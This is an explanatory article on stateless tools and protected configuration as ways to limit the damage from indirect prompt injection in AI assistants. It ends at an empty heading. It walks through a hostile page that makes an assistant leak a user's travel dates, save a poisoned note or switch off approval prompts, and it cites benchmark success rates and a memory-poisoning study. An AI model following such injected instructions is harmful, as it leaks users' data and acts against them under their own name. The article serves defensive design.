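# Stateless Tools and Protected Configuration: Two Security Design Principles for AI Assistants

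## How an assistant's tool calls come to be manipulated

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file. It is built around a large language model, which can only read and produce text, so the assistant does everything else through tools. These are functions outside the model, such as a web fetch or a file write, that the model can request. Much of what the model reads comes from strangers, and a web page, email or shared document may contain instructions that an attacker wrote for the assistant. Language models tend to act on such instructions, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. Nobody has found a complete fix, so some designers try to limit what an assistant can do once an attacker has influenced it. Two design principles serve this purpose, one about what tools store and the other about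 what they may change. The reasons for both start with how a single tool call works.

### What happens in one tool call

A tool call is a request by the model to run a tool with given arguments. Suppose a user types: "The manual for my boiler is at this address. Is the next service due before we leave for Spain on the 3rd?" The ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, combines the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's question into one text and passes it to the model. The model cannot open the address itself, but it can output a short piece of text in an agreed format, naming a tool (fetch a page) and its arguments (the address). The harness scans the output for that format, extracts the arguments and runs the tool. It then adds the result, here the text of the manual, to the earlier input and runs the model again. This repeats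 until the model outputs an answer instead of another tool call. Willison (2023) describes this loop in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* and mentions that his own simplified version took a few dozen lines of Python.

The model only proposes actions, which the harness then executes or rejects. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around this division for agents that work on local files and programs, in which the host application authorises the model's proposals. Jin, Jiao and Tong do not claim that the design formally guarantees safety. But any limits on an assistant that do not depend on the model's judgement are enforced in the harness, by ordinary code.

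The weakness arises when the tool returns its result, because the manual enters the same stream of text as the user's question and the developer's instructions. A conventional program can keep its instructions separate from its data, but a language model has a single input. The harness can mark the fetched text with labels, but the labels are also text that the model must interpret. As early as 2023, Willison listed delimiters, system prompts and AI-based detection among the remedies people had tried and found inadequate.

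### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, as a customer might with a shop's chatbot. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines indirect injection as the case where malicious instructions sit in external content (a document, a web page, an email, a code repository, a tool result) and enter the model's input later, through the application's normal operation.

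Indirect attacks matter far more than direct ones for a personal assistant, since users seldom have a reason to attack their own assistant. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an email containing hidden instructions to send out all recent internal communications. The system card adds that one such text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes the page, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim.

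Jailbreaking is related but different. It usually means getting a model to break its safety policies, for instance by writing something dangerous, whereas an injected instruction may call only for an ordinary act such as sending an email. A model that refuses every request that is harmful in the usual sense may still send an email to the wrong person. Computer security has an older name for this situation, the confused deputy, meaning a program that a party with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Here the deputy is the assistant, which can send mail from the user's account when the attacker cannot.

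The harness can filter out tool calls that appear in web pages, and Willison points out that this is the easy part. But the attacker doesn't need to write the call, because a sentence in plain English is enough to make the model produce a well-formed call of its own. The harness then receives the same kind of request it would receive if the user had wanted the action. The attacker's influence can be slight. For example, the user may have asked to send a message, and the attacker may have changed only the recipient. A tool call counts as manipulated whenever an attacker has influenced either the choice of tool or the arguments.

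### One hostile page and four tools

In the boiler example, suppose the assistant has four tools. One fetches a page. One saves a note, which the harness shows the model at the start of every later session (a session is one continuous conversation or task). One sends a message from the user's email account. One changes a setting of the assistant itself, such as which tool calls need the user's approval. The page at the address looks like a manual, but it includes a paragraph of instructions for AI assistants that human readers can't see. The model reads the paragraph and, this time, follows the instructions.

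Fetching a web page sends information out as well as bringing it in, because the request carries data in the address. The user's question indicates that the house will be empty from the 3rd, and a fetch to an attacker's server can deliver that date to the server's logs. Willison warns that such leaks can happen invisibly, and that blocking web requests does not prevent them all, because data can also leave through a link that the user clicks or an image that the assistant displays. The fetch tool also brings in more of the attacker's text, from pages that the attacker can rewrite at any time.

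An attacker can also use the message tool to leak data, and can send it to any recipient. Because the message goes out under the user's name, a colleague who would ignore a stranger's request for a document may well answer it. If the colleague has an assistant that reads incoming mail, the message can also carry the injection to that assistant. The user usually can't take back a message once it is sent.

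When a hostile page gets an assistant to save a note, no data leaves and nothing visible happens at the time. The attacker benefits later, when the user opens a new session on another subject and the harness loads the note. The page is gone by then, but its instruction remains among the user's own notes. Natanzi and Tang list stored memory as a separate route of injection, alongside user input, retrieved content and tool output. Stored notes can also expose private information from one task in another, a case Jin and colleagues include in their table of threats.

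The settings tool has the widest effect because it acts on the harness and can change the limits that ordinary code places on the other three tools. If the attacker uses it to switch off approval for outgoing messages, every later message is sent without approval, including messages in sessions that have nothing to do with boilers.

### How often injection still succeeds

These attacks matter because models still sometimes comply with them, though much less often than they did. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that in a test of that model by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. In July 2026 Anthropic reported success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks. The two sets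 of figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ. On the newer benchmark, the success rate within fifteen attempts was 5.5% against the preceding Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, the success rate after a hundred attempts would be about 99%, but the measured rate was 63%. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeed easily in some situations and never in others. Earlier results are consistent with this. Citing the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, while in a graphical interface a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached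 78.6% by the 200th. An average over situations is therefore a poor guide to an assistant's risk in a particular one.

A fixed list of attacks also overstates the security of any model whose developers know the list. Anthropic acknowledges this and runs further tests with attackers who refine their methods. The figures below are for models with extended thinking, which write out intermediate reasoning before they act. The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second filter also blocks dangerous tool calls.

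| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The middle row's rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about one time in thirteen. It is harder to judge how far the table's results apply to real use. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot rehearse against the target or try hundreds of times unnoticed, which suggests lower rates in practice. But the coding attacker had trained on earlier models, not on Opus 5 itself, so that row may understate Opus 5's vulnerability.

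The Decoder reported the zero in the last column under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also covers only one company's model, running in that company's own product with its strongest safeguards on. According to the same article, OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

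Robustness does not rise steadily with each new model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the hijacking rate in the browser test without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Yet in the same setting Anthropic measured 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The rates vary even more between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with results up to December 2026, uses version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so its figures are not a continuation of those from July. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within fifteen attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*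 reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Designers of an assistant that lets users choose the model therefore have to plan for the least robust models as well as the most robust.

More training may not close the gap as quickly as developers hope. They commonly harden a model by collecting attacks that work and retraining it on them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH did this with a small model, using attacks from two tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. When tested against new attacks, the model trained on the larger collection failed on as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The test was small and focused on known weak spots, although the pattern recurred in three of the four set-ups. The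 researchers attribute the result at least partly to the larger collection consisting mostly of a few tricks in new wording. Their own training method, which rewards variety of technique, kept the average success rate of off-the-shelf attacks below half a percent, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

### Limiting what a manipulated call can do

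A low attack success rate protects an individual user better than a population of users. If assistants read a hostile page 100,000 times and the attack works 0.2% of the time, about 200 of those readings end in a manipulated call. This calculation is crude, since a given text may work nearly always or never, but it shows how an attack can be worthwhile even when its success rate sounds negligible. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

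Asking the user to confirm each call would help only if the user read the questions, and Willison expected people to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He also objected that an assistant which needs approval for everything no longer removes any tedium. Discarding every suspicious document can also stop the assistant from finishing the user's task. In one test described by Help Net Security, an agent behind the detection tool PromptGuard completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time while under attack. Such measures can lower the number of manipulated calls, but a designer still has to assume that some will get through and decide in advance how much they can do.

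The established rule for this is least privilege, which means giving a component no more authority than its task needs. Natanzi and Tang list it among the defences against attackers who control external content, and Jin and colleagues pair it with the threat of an agent that modifies files outside its task. Applied strictly, it would give the assistant in the example only the fetch tool, restricted to one address, because answering a question about a boiler requires nothing else. But a general assistant has to be ready for tasks that nobody has specified yet, so its designer cannot tailor the tools to each one. The designer can instead withhold kinds of authority that few tasks need and that are very valuable to an attacker.

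The principle of stateless tools says that a tool should keep nothing from one call that could change how a later call behaves, which removes an attacker's influence over later calls. The principle of protected configuration says that an assistant should have no tool that changes the configuration of the system it runs on, which removes an attacker's control over the assistant's own rules. In the example, these principles rule out the note tool and the settings tool in their current form. They still allow the fetch and message tools, so the assistant could still have followed the hostile page's instructions and told a stranger when the house would be empty.

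## What makes a tool stateless

In the boiler example, the note tool clearly keeps information between calls. The other tools are harder to judge. The fetch tool may keep a copy of the page to save time, the message tool leaves a message in somebody's mailbox, and even the connection between the assistant and a tool can carry information from one request to the next. Engineers call all of this retained information state. A designer who wants stateless tools must first decide which kinds of state would make a tool count as stateful.

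### Four places where state can live

One place where state can be kept is the connection between the harness and the tool. Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers, which are programs that offer tools. Until July 2026, the application and server began each MCP connection by agreeing on a protocol version and optional features, and both relied on that agreement until the connection ended. The list of tools could also change during the connection. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) describes a database server with a tool for connecting to a database. Once the model had called it, two more tools appeared, one for running queries and one for listing tables.

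A tool can also keep state in its own process, the running program that carries out the calls. A shell, which executes typed commands, may keep track of its current directory. A browser tool may keep a page open with the user logged in. This state disappears when the program stops, but the application that started it controls when that happens, and the tool's author often can't predict it.

A tool also acts on the outside world, such as mailboxes, files, databases and other people's websites. Changes there outlast both the connection and the process, and the purpose of a calendar or file tool is to make such lasting changes.

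Finally, the assistant has its own memory, which consists of the current session's text and saved notes. A hostile page can keep affecting the model's choices through the session text, even if the fetch tool discarded the page immediately. Saved notes last into later sessions.

Engineers can remove state from one of these places without changing the others, so calling a system stateless is clear only if you specify which place you mean.

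### A definition and a test

For security purposes, a tool is stateless if its result depends only on its arguments and on data that its earlier calls did not write. The result includes what the tool does as well as what it returns. For example, a message tool that uses a default recipient saved by an earlier call is stateful, even if it always returns "sent".

The definition has a second half because nearly every useful tool reads something besides its arguments. The fetch tool returns new text when the publisher updates the boiler manual, but the tool did not cause that change. A call's result is *r* = *f*(*a*, *w*), where *a* stands for the arguments and *w* for everything else the tool reads. The tool is stateless if *w* would have been the same had its earlier calls never happened.

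One test for statelessness uses two identical copies of the system. A tester runs some earlier calls in only one copy, then makes the same call with the same arguments in both, keeping the outside world otherwise equal. If the results differ, the tool has carried something over from the earlier calls. For state in the process, a developer can approximate this test by restarting the program and comparing results. State in the outside world is harder to test because nobody can reset the web and repeat a call under the same conditions.

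Because the test holds the arguments fixed, it can't detect influence that passes through the model. For example, text from a web page might stay in the session and lead the model to email a stranger three calls later. Every tool involved may pass the test, even though the page's text shaped the arguments of the email call.

Pairs of tools pose a harder problem. An assistant might have one tool that writes files and another that reads them. Each passes as stateless on its own, because the first never reads what it wrote and the second writes nothing. Together they can save a sentence from a hostile page and present it to the model a week later, just as the note tool does. The phrase "its earlier calls" therefore has to cover calls to every tool the assistant has. Strictly speaking, statelessness is a property of a set of tools, and adding one harmless-looking tool can make a stateless set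 stateful.

### Read-only, idempotent and sandboxed tools

Several older ideas resemble statelessness, and two of them have precise definitions in HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with websites. Every HTTP request specifies a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or DELETE to remove something. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, calls a method safe if it leads to a read-only operation. A server may still write to its logs or keep statistics when it answers a safe request, because the client didn't request those changes.

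Browsers rely on this distinction. If a website made logging out a GET request, a browser that loads links in advance could log its user out by accident. The HTTP standard, *RFC 9110*, also recommends that browsers distinguish safe from unsafe methods when presenting actions, so that users can learn of an unsafe action before the browser requests it, much as an approval prompt lets them do in an AI assistant.

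MDN's *Idempotent* defines a method as idempotent if making the request several times has the same intended effect as making it once. Deleting a file is idempotent because the second attempt removes nothing further. IANA's official *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) marks DELETE as idempotent but not safe, and GET as both idempotent and safe. A client can repeat an idempotent request when it doesn't know whether the first one arrived.

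A tool can be idempotent or read-only without being stateless. The settings tool in the boiler example is idempotent, since switching off approval twice has the same effect as switching it off once, but the first call changes how every later message is sent. A developer might well label a tool that shows "the next ten results" of a search read-only, because it doesn't alter the data it searches, but the tool has to store its position in the results between calls.

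| Tool | Read-only | Idempotent | Stateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page and keep no copy | yes | yes | yes |
| Show the next ten search results | yes, as regards the data | no | no |
| Switch off approval for messages | no | yes | no |
| Send a message | no | no | yes, if no tool reads the mail |

If no tool in a set writes anything anywhere, including in its own process, the set is stateless because there is nothing to carry over. HTTP safety is a slightly weaker condition, since a server may still log safe requests. An assistant that can request pages from a server and read that server's logs can therefore store text using only safe requests.

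Sandboxing and statelessness are separate properties. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses a tool can reach, but it may persist for weeks, so a command that an attacker injects on Monday can leave a file there that affects work on Friday. A stateless tool may run outside any sandbox and do serious damage in a single call. A designer who wants both protections can discard the sandbox after each call or session, which limits how long its contents last as well as what the tool can reach.

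MCP lets server developers label each tool with some of these properties. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations describes four labels: whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes may be destructive, whether it is idempotent, and whether it interacts with an open world of outside parties. If a tool has no labels, the harness should assume the riskier value for each. A harness might skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool, or retry an idempotent one after a failure. Developers have also proposed a label for statelessness, but it isn't among the four in that March 2026 post.

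Such a label would be of limited help, because a server can mislabel its tools. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the labels were first discussed, asking how a harness could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to treat the labels as hints. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page requires harnesses to distrust annotations from any server they don't already trust. Where a guarantee is necessary, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing. To enforce statelessness, a harness can start a local tool afresh for each call and give it nowhere to write, but it has no comparable way to check what a remote server stores.

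### Fielding's constraint

The designers of the web faced a similar choice, and Roy Fielding's 2000 doctoral dissertation gives the standard account of it. It describes the web's architecture as a set of constraints, each with benefits and drawbacks. Under the stateless constraint, every request from a client must contain all the information the server needs to interpret it. Only the client stores the state of the session.

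Fielding listed three benefits of statelessness. A monitoring program can interpret a request fully from that request alone, which he called visibility. Recovery from partial failures is easier, because a server that crashes between requests loses no session data. A server can also handle more clients, since it can free its resources after each request. However, the client has to send the same data repeatedly, which may slow the network. Fielding also noted that the server gives up some control, because the application depends on clients behaving correctly.

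For an AI assistant, visibility is the benefit most relevant to security. A harness can evaluate "send this text to this address" from the call alone. To evaluate "send the draft to the current contact", it needs a record of which earlier calls wrote the draft and chose the contact, and whether a stranger's text influenced them. The loss of control is also more serious than it was on the early web, because the side that keeps track of the session includes a language model, which strangers can influence.

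The web soon broke the constraint with cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site gives to a browser, which returns it with every later request. Many sites use one to look up a visitor's stored session. *Roy Fielding's REST dissertation*, a blog post about the dissertation, quotes his complaint that cookies do not fit the web's model of application state and often cause confusion. MCP's designers started with a mechanism much like a cookie and dropped it in 2026.

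### The MCP revision of July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, the near-final version of the new protocol, illustrates the change with a search for otters. In the November 2025 version, the harness first sends a request with the protocol version, its own name and the optional features it supports. The server replies with a session identifier. The harness attaches this identifier to every later request, including the search, so these requests must go to the copy of the server that issued it. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that the opening exchange was mandatory, but servers could choose whether to issue identifiers.

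Under the version of 28 July 2026, the harness sends a single request containing the protocol version, the method (call a tool), the name of the tool (search), the argument (otters) and some information about the harness. Any copy of the server can answer it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers from relying on earlier requests for this context, even requests sent over the same connection. The server must reject a request that omits the protocol version or the list of optional features.

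The overhead Fielding describes is only a few lines of repeated metadata here, which is trivial next to the conversation that the harness passes to the model at every step. A less obvious drawback is that, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, a harness can no longer resume a response that breaks off midway and has to send the request again as a new one. Repeating a search is harmless, but if the request was to send a message, the message may already have gone out, and the recipient then gets it twice. Dropping state from the connection thus makes idempotent tools more valuable.

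The main motive was scale. A busy service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. With sessions, the operator had to route each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement calls the stateless core one of the features developers requested most, because they wanted better reliability and scalability. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says it makes servers simpler to build and scale, and lists the hardening of authorization separately.

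Another of Alexander's reasons was that a session had no settled definition. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web applications typically opened one per page load. A shopping basket that a server attached to the session might therefore vanish before the next call or appear in every conversation the user had that day. The second outcome is also a security problem, because items added under an attacker's influence in one conversation would remain in the next.

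The security claims for the revision were modest. The security section of SEP-2575, the Model Context Protocol proposal that removed the opening exchange, warns that servers must now authenticate each request separately and reports no other new concerns. Alexander argues that the old identifiers were already risky. The official Python software for building servers found a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the same person was still calling, so any other logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session. The new version also lets a server ask the user a question only while handling a request from that user's harness.

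These checks all concern who is calling and when. Prompt injection gets past them because the manipulated call comes from the legitimate user's harness, with valid credentials.

One change directly narrows an attacker's options. The list of tools may no longer vary as a side effect of other requests on the connection, a rule meant to let harnesses reuse a saved list. The database server in Alexander's example must list its query tool from the start and make calls to it fail until a database is connected. A manipulated call can no longer add tools to the list this way. The list can still change for other reasons, such as a new server version or a change in the user's permissions.

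Few servers seem to have needed sessions. Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, and 90.0% did not use the session identifier in their own code. Only 2.5% stored application data under it, and another 1.2% used it for routing or authentication. These figures are weak evidence of how many servers are stateless, because the most common stateful servers, according to Alexander, run on the user's own machine and keep their data in the server process without any identifier. He thinks their developers should stop relying on this, but the revision doesn't break these servers.

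Advice to people who build individual tools is also mostly about reliability. The notes *Designing tools without persistent state between invocations* are based on *AI Blindspots*, a collection that the programmer Edward Yang published in March 2025. The problems listed include confusion over the working directory, environment variables that alter a tool's behaviour, and expired logins, none of which requires an attacker. The notes allow state where it is unavoidable, provided the tool tracks it and reports changes. That may keep a model from losing track of that state, but an attacker's instruction can persist just as well in state the model can see.

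### Handles and who owns them

A stateless protocol can carry stateful tools, as HTTP has done for decades. SEP-2575 prefers requests that contain everything the server needs. Where that is impractical, it prefers that each request include a reference to the stored state, with hidden state as a last resort. In MCP, this reference is called a handle. For example, the model calls a tool that creates a basket, and the server returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. To add shoes, the model calls another tool with the identifier and the product as arguments, and the server uses the identifier to find the basket. MCP treats the identifier as ordinary text.

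By the definition above, these basket tools are as stateful as before. The revision moved the reference to the basket from the connection to the arguments but left the contents on the server.

Replacing sessions with handles lets assistants share some state without sharing all of it. Alexander imagines an assistant that starts several others to research products in parallel. They should all add to one basket, but each needs its own browser. A session would make them share both or neither, but with handles the first assistant can give the others the basket's identifier and let each open its own browser. Handles also survive a restart because they are part of the saved conversation. Widely used services such as GitHub and Stripe already worked this way, with pull request numbers and customer identifiers.

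But handles also give the model a job that the harness used to do. Under the old protocol, ordinary code attached the session identifier to each request. Now the model copies the handle itself, and other text it reads may lead it to use a different one. Alexander discusses the risk that a model will garble a handle or lose it when the harness condenses a long conversation, but he considers current models reliable at retaining and copying handles. Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. A hostile page might contain the handle of another customer's basket, and the assistant would then alter that basket. Or an attacker might create a basket and put its handle on the page, hoping the assistant will add the user's address to the basket, where the attacker can read it.

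The server has to prevent this, because only the server has a record of whose basket it is. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says servers should never treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each item under both the user's identity and the handle, and taking the identity from the verified login rather than from anything the client supplies. If the model then presents someone else's handle, the server looks for it under the logged-in user's identity and finds nothing. Alexander compares this to the identifier of a Google document, which is visible in browser histories while a separate list determines who may open the file.

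A server without logins can't make this check, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander advises such servers to generate handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and to let them expire. (The standard format he suggests, UUIDv4, has only 122 random bits, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.) Long random handles are impractical to guess, but they don't protect against an attacker who created the basket and is offering its handle to the assistant.

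Even a perfect ownership check can't distinguish between the user's own baskets. If the assistant manages a private order and an office order, injected text can induce it to mix them up, and the check will still pass because both baskets belong to the user. A harness could reduce this risk by refusing any handle that no tool has returned in the current session, but this would also prevent the user from picking up an old basket in a new conversation, an ability Alexander counts among the benefits of handles.

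When a server needs to ask the user something in the middle of a call, the revised protocol uses an arrangement closer to Fielding's. The server returns its question ("Delete 3 files?") with a block of encoded data recording its progress. The harness sends the block back with the user's answer, so the server doesn't need to store anything in between, and any copy of it can finish the job. The model doesn't handle the block, but the server should still verify that the block comes back unaltered. In the example from the release-candidate post, the block is a readable list of the three files in a standard encoding, so anyone able to change it could change what gets deleted.

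### Hard cases

A shell that keeps its working directory between calls is stateful. If one call moves it to another directory, a later command to delete everything "here" deletes different files. The usual fix is to start a new shell for each call and pass the directory as an argument. This removes the state in the process and makes the directory the command will affect visible to the harness. But a command can still write a file to disk that later commands read or run, so a shell with a permanent disk is stateful however often the harness restarts it. To be stateless, it would need a disk that the harness resets after every call, and then it could no longer build a program in several steps. Losing that kind of continuity makes a tool less useful, and researchers can measure by how much.

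A cache is a store of earlier results that a tool keeps to answer faster. Suppose the fetch tool keeps each page for an hour. If the page hasn't changed, the cached copy is identical to a fresh one, and the earlier call has affected only the speed. If the page has changed, the result depends on something an earlier call wrote, so the tool isn't stateless. For example, the owner of a hacked website may remove the hostile text within minutes, while the assistant keeps reading it for the rest of the hour. A cache can avoid this problem by first checking with the website that its copy is still current, which adds a short request each time.

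The MCP revision encourages caching, because tool lists no longer depend on a session. Servers must now state how long a harness may keep a list (five minutes in one of the specification's examples) and whether different users may share it. Removing sessions can therefore lead harnesses to store more copies of these lists, including the tool descriptions that the model reads.

A tool that inserts a row into a database may keep nothing in its process and return only "done". Whether it is stateless depends on who can read the database. If only human auditors can read the rows, later tool calls can't depend on them. If the assistant also has a query tool, the two tools together keep state, like the file writer and the file reader, because the assistant can read back what it stored. Many databases also number their rows, so an insert tool that returns "row 42" reveals that 41 others came before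 it. Under a strict reading of the definition, that is state, but an attacker could hardly use it to pass on an instruction, so a sensible designer would allow it.

A tool that sends messages can pass the test for statelessness and still do lasting harm. It takes a recipient and a text, sends the message, and keeps no record of it, so its next call behaves exactly as if the first had never happened. But the recipient still has the message, so the harm is already done when the first call ends.

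The email-sending tool also stops being stateless once the assistant can read mail. Injected text could make the assistant send a message to the user's own address, and the assistant might read that message in another session and mistake it for something the user wrote. To keep the combination of sending and reading stateless, the designer would have to hide from the assistant every message it had sent and every reply that quotes one.

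## Why statelessness limits the damage

Keeping tools stateless takes effort and sacrifices some convenience. The argument for doing it anyway has three premises: an attacker will eventually manipulate some tool call, the harm from that call consists of its immediate effect and its influence on later calls, and a stateless tool blocks any influence that would have passed through it. If all three hold and the influence has no other path, the attacker has to succeed again each time they want something from the assistant.

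### The premises

The first premise requires only that attacks sometimes succeed. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes how 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could keep adjusting their text succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants got past all 12. That test is a year old, and the best models now resist attacks far better, but their remaining failures add up across many users.

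For the second premise, we can write the harm of a manipulated call as *h* = *d* + *f*, where *d* is the direct effect and *f* is the harm done through later calls. The influence behind *f* can travel through storage that the designer controls, the text of the conversation, or the outside world. Stateless tools close the first route, more or less by definition, but leave the other two open and *d* unchanged. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how important the first route is, which a simple calculation can roughly indicate.

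### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a user opens 100 sessions, each with a 1% chance that a hostile text takes effect. Call a session compromised if an attacker's instruction steers the assistant during it. If nothing survives from one session to the next, the expected number of compromised sessions is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Now suppose that every successful injection leaves behind something that steers all later sessions. Session number *i* is clean only if every injection up to and including that session failed, which has probability 0.99^*i*. The expected number of compromised sessions is the sum of 1 − 0.99^*i* over all hundred:

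100 − (0.99 + 0.99^2 + … + 0.99^100) = 100 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01 ≈ 100 − 62.8 = 37.2

If the harness erases all stored state after every tenth session, the same sum applies to each block of ten sessions. Each block contributes 10 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.99^10) / 0.01 ≈ 0.53 compromised sessions, so ten blocks contribute about 5.3. The table gives the results for other intervals and for a lower chance of injection.

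| Harness erases state | Compromised sessions in 100, at 1% per session | At 0.2% per session |
|---|---|---|
| after every session | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| every 5 sessions | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| every 10 sessions | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| every 25 sessions | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| every 50 sessions | 21.8 | 4.9 |
| never | 37.2 | 9.5 |

Making the model five times as robust while keeping state forever lowers the expected number of compromised sessions from 37.2 to 9.5. Erasing state after every session, with the original model, lowers it to 1. When injection is unlikely, erasing state every *k* sessions results in about (*k* + 1)/2 times as many compromised sessions as erasing it after every session. As models improve, the total damage falls, but persistence accounts for a larger share of it.

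The chance of at least one compromised session doesn't depend on how often the harness erases state, so it is the same in every row of a column. At 1% per session, the chance over 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Stateless tools therefore don't hinder an attacker who needs only one session, for instance to copy a password.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, that nobody detects a compromise and that every success always persists. All three assumptions raise the figure of 37. If someone had a 10% chance of noticing and cleaning up the compromise after each affected session and before the next, the total would be about 8.

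The figure of 37 for the persistent assistant assumes that compromises in different sessions are independent. The figure of 1 for the stateless assistant doesn't need this assumption, because expected values add up whether or not events are related. Suppose one user in a hundred reads a hostile page in every session and the attack always works, while the other 99 never meet one. The average is still one compromised session per user, but persistence adds nothing, because all of the unlucky user's sessions were already compromised. Real attacks fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Since injections tend to work easily in some situations and never in others, 37 is probably too high for an average user.

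A user who has been attacked recovers quickly if the assistant is stateless. Once the publisher removes the hostile page or the developer fixes the model, the attack no longer affects new sessions. If the assistant could save notes, a malicious note saved before the fix would still affect it afterward.

### How firmly a stored instruction steers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested the assumption that persistence is certain fairly directly. They took 36 tools from each of two frameworks for building AI agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a twin labelled risky. The assistant was supposed to prefer the safe version by default. They then stored a preference for the risky twin in the assistant's memory, cleared the conversation and gave the assistant an ordinary task. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the risky tool in 97.2%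 to 100% of trials. The models never used it when the memory was empty or held a preference for the safe tool.

In another test, the stored preference was for a faster workflow, and the assistants skipped or reordered required steps in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. The preference for risky tools still affected the assistants' choices after more than 30 rounds of other tasks. It also returned after the user said in conversation that they wanted the safe tools, because this did not remove the stored entry. Adding 100 harmless entries to the memory barely weakened the effect, and the success rate stayed between 91.7% and 100%.

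The researchers planted the preference by asking the assistant to remember it, and the model had system instructions to follow stored preferences, so an assistant that obeyed the entry was working as intended. These figures therefore measure how strongly a stored instruction influences the assistant. They don't measure how often a web page could get one stored.

In one variant, a model summarized the exchange before anything was stored in memory. The hostile preference survived in only 61.1% to 63.9% of trials, though it worked every time it survived. If 64% of the successful injections in the calculation above left a lasting trace, the expected number of compromised sessions would be about 27 instead of 37.

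Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the memory but storing the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and telling the model that the rules take priority. With GPT-5 mini, the attack's success rate fell to 8.3% in one framework and 5.6% in the other. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell to 2.8% in LangChain but only to 58.3% in LlamaIndex, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it remained at 63.9% and 100%. A defence that varies this much with the surrounding software is hard to rely on, whereas removing the store doesn't depend on how a model ranks rules against preferences.

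### From a web page into memory

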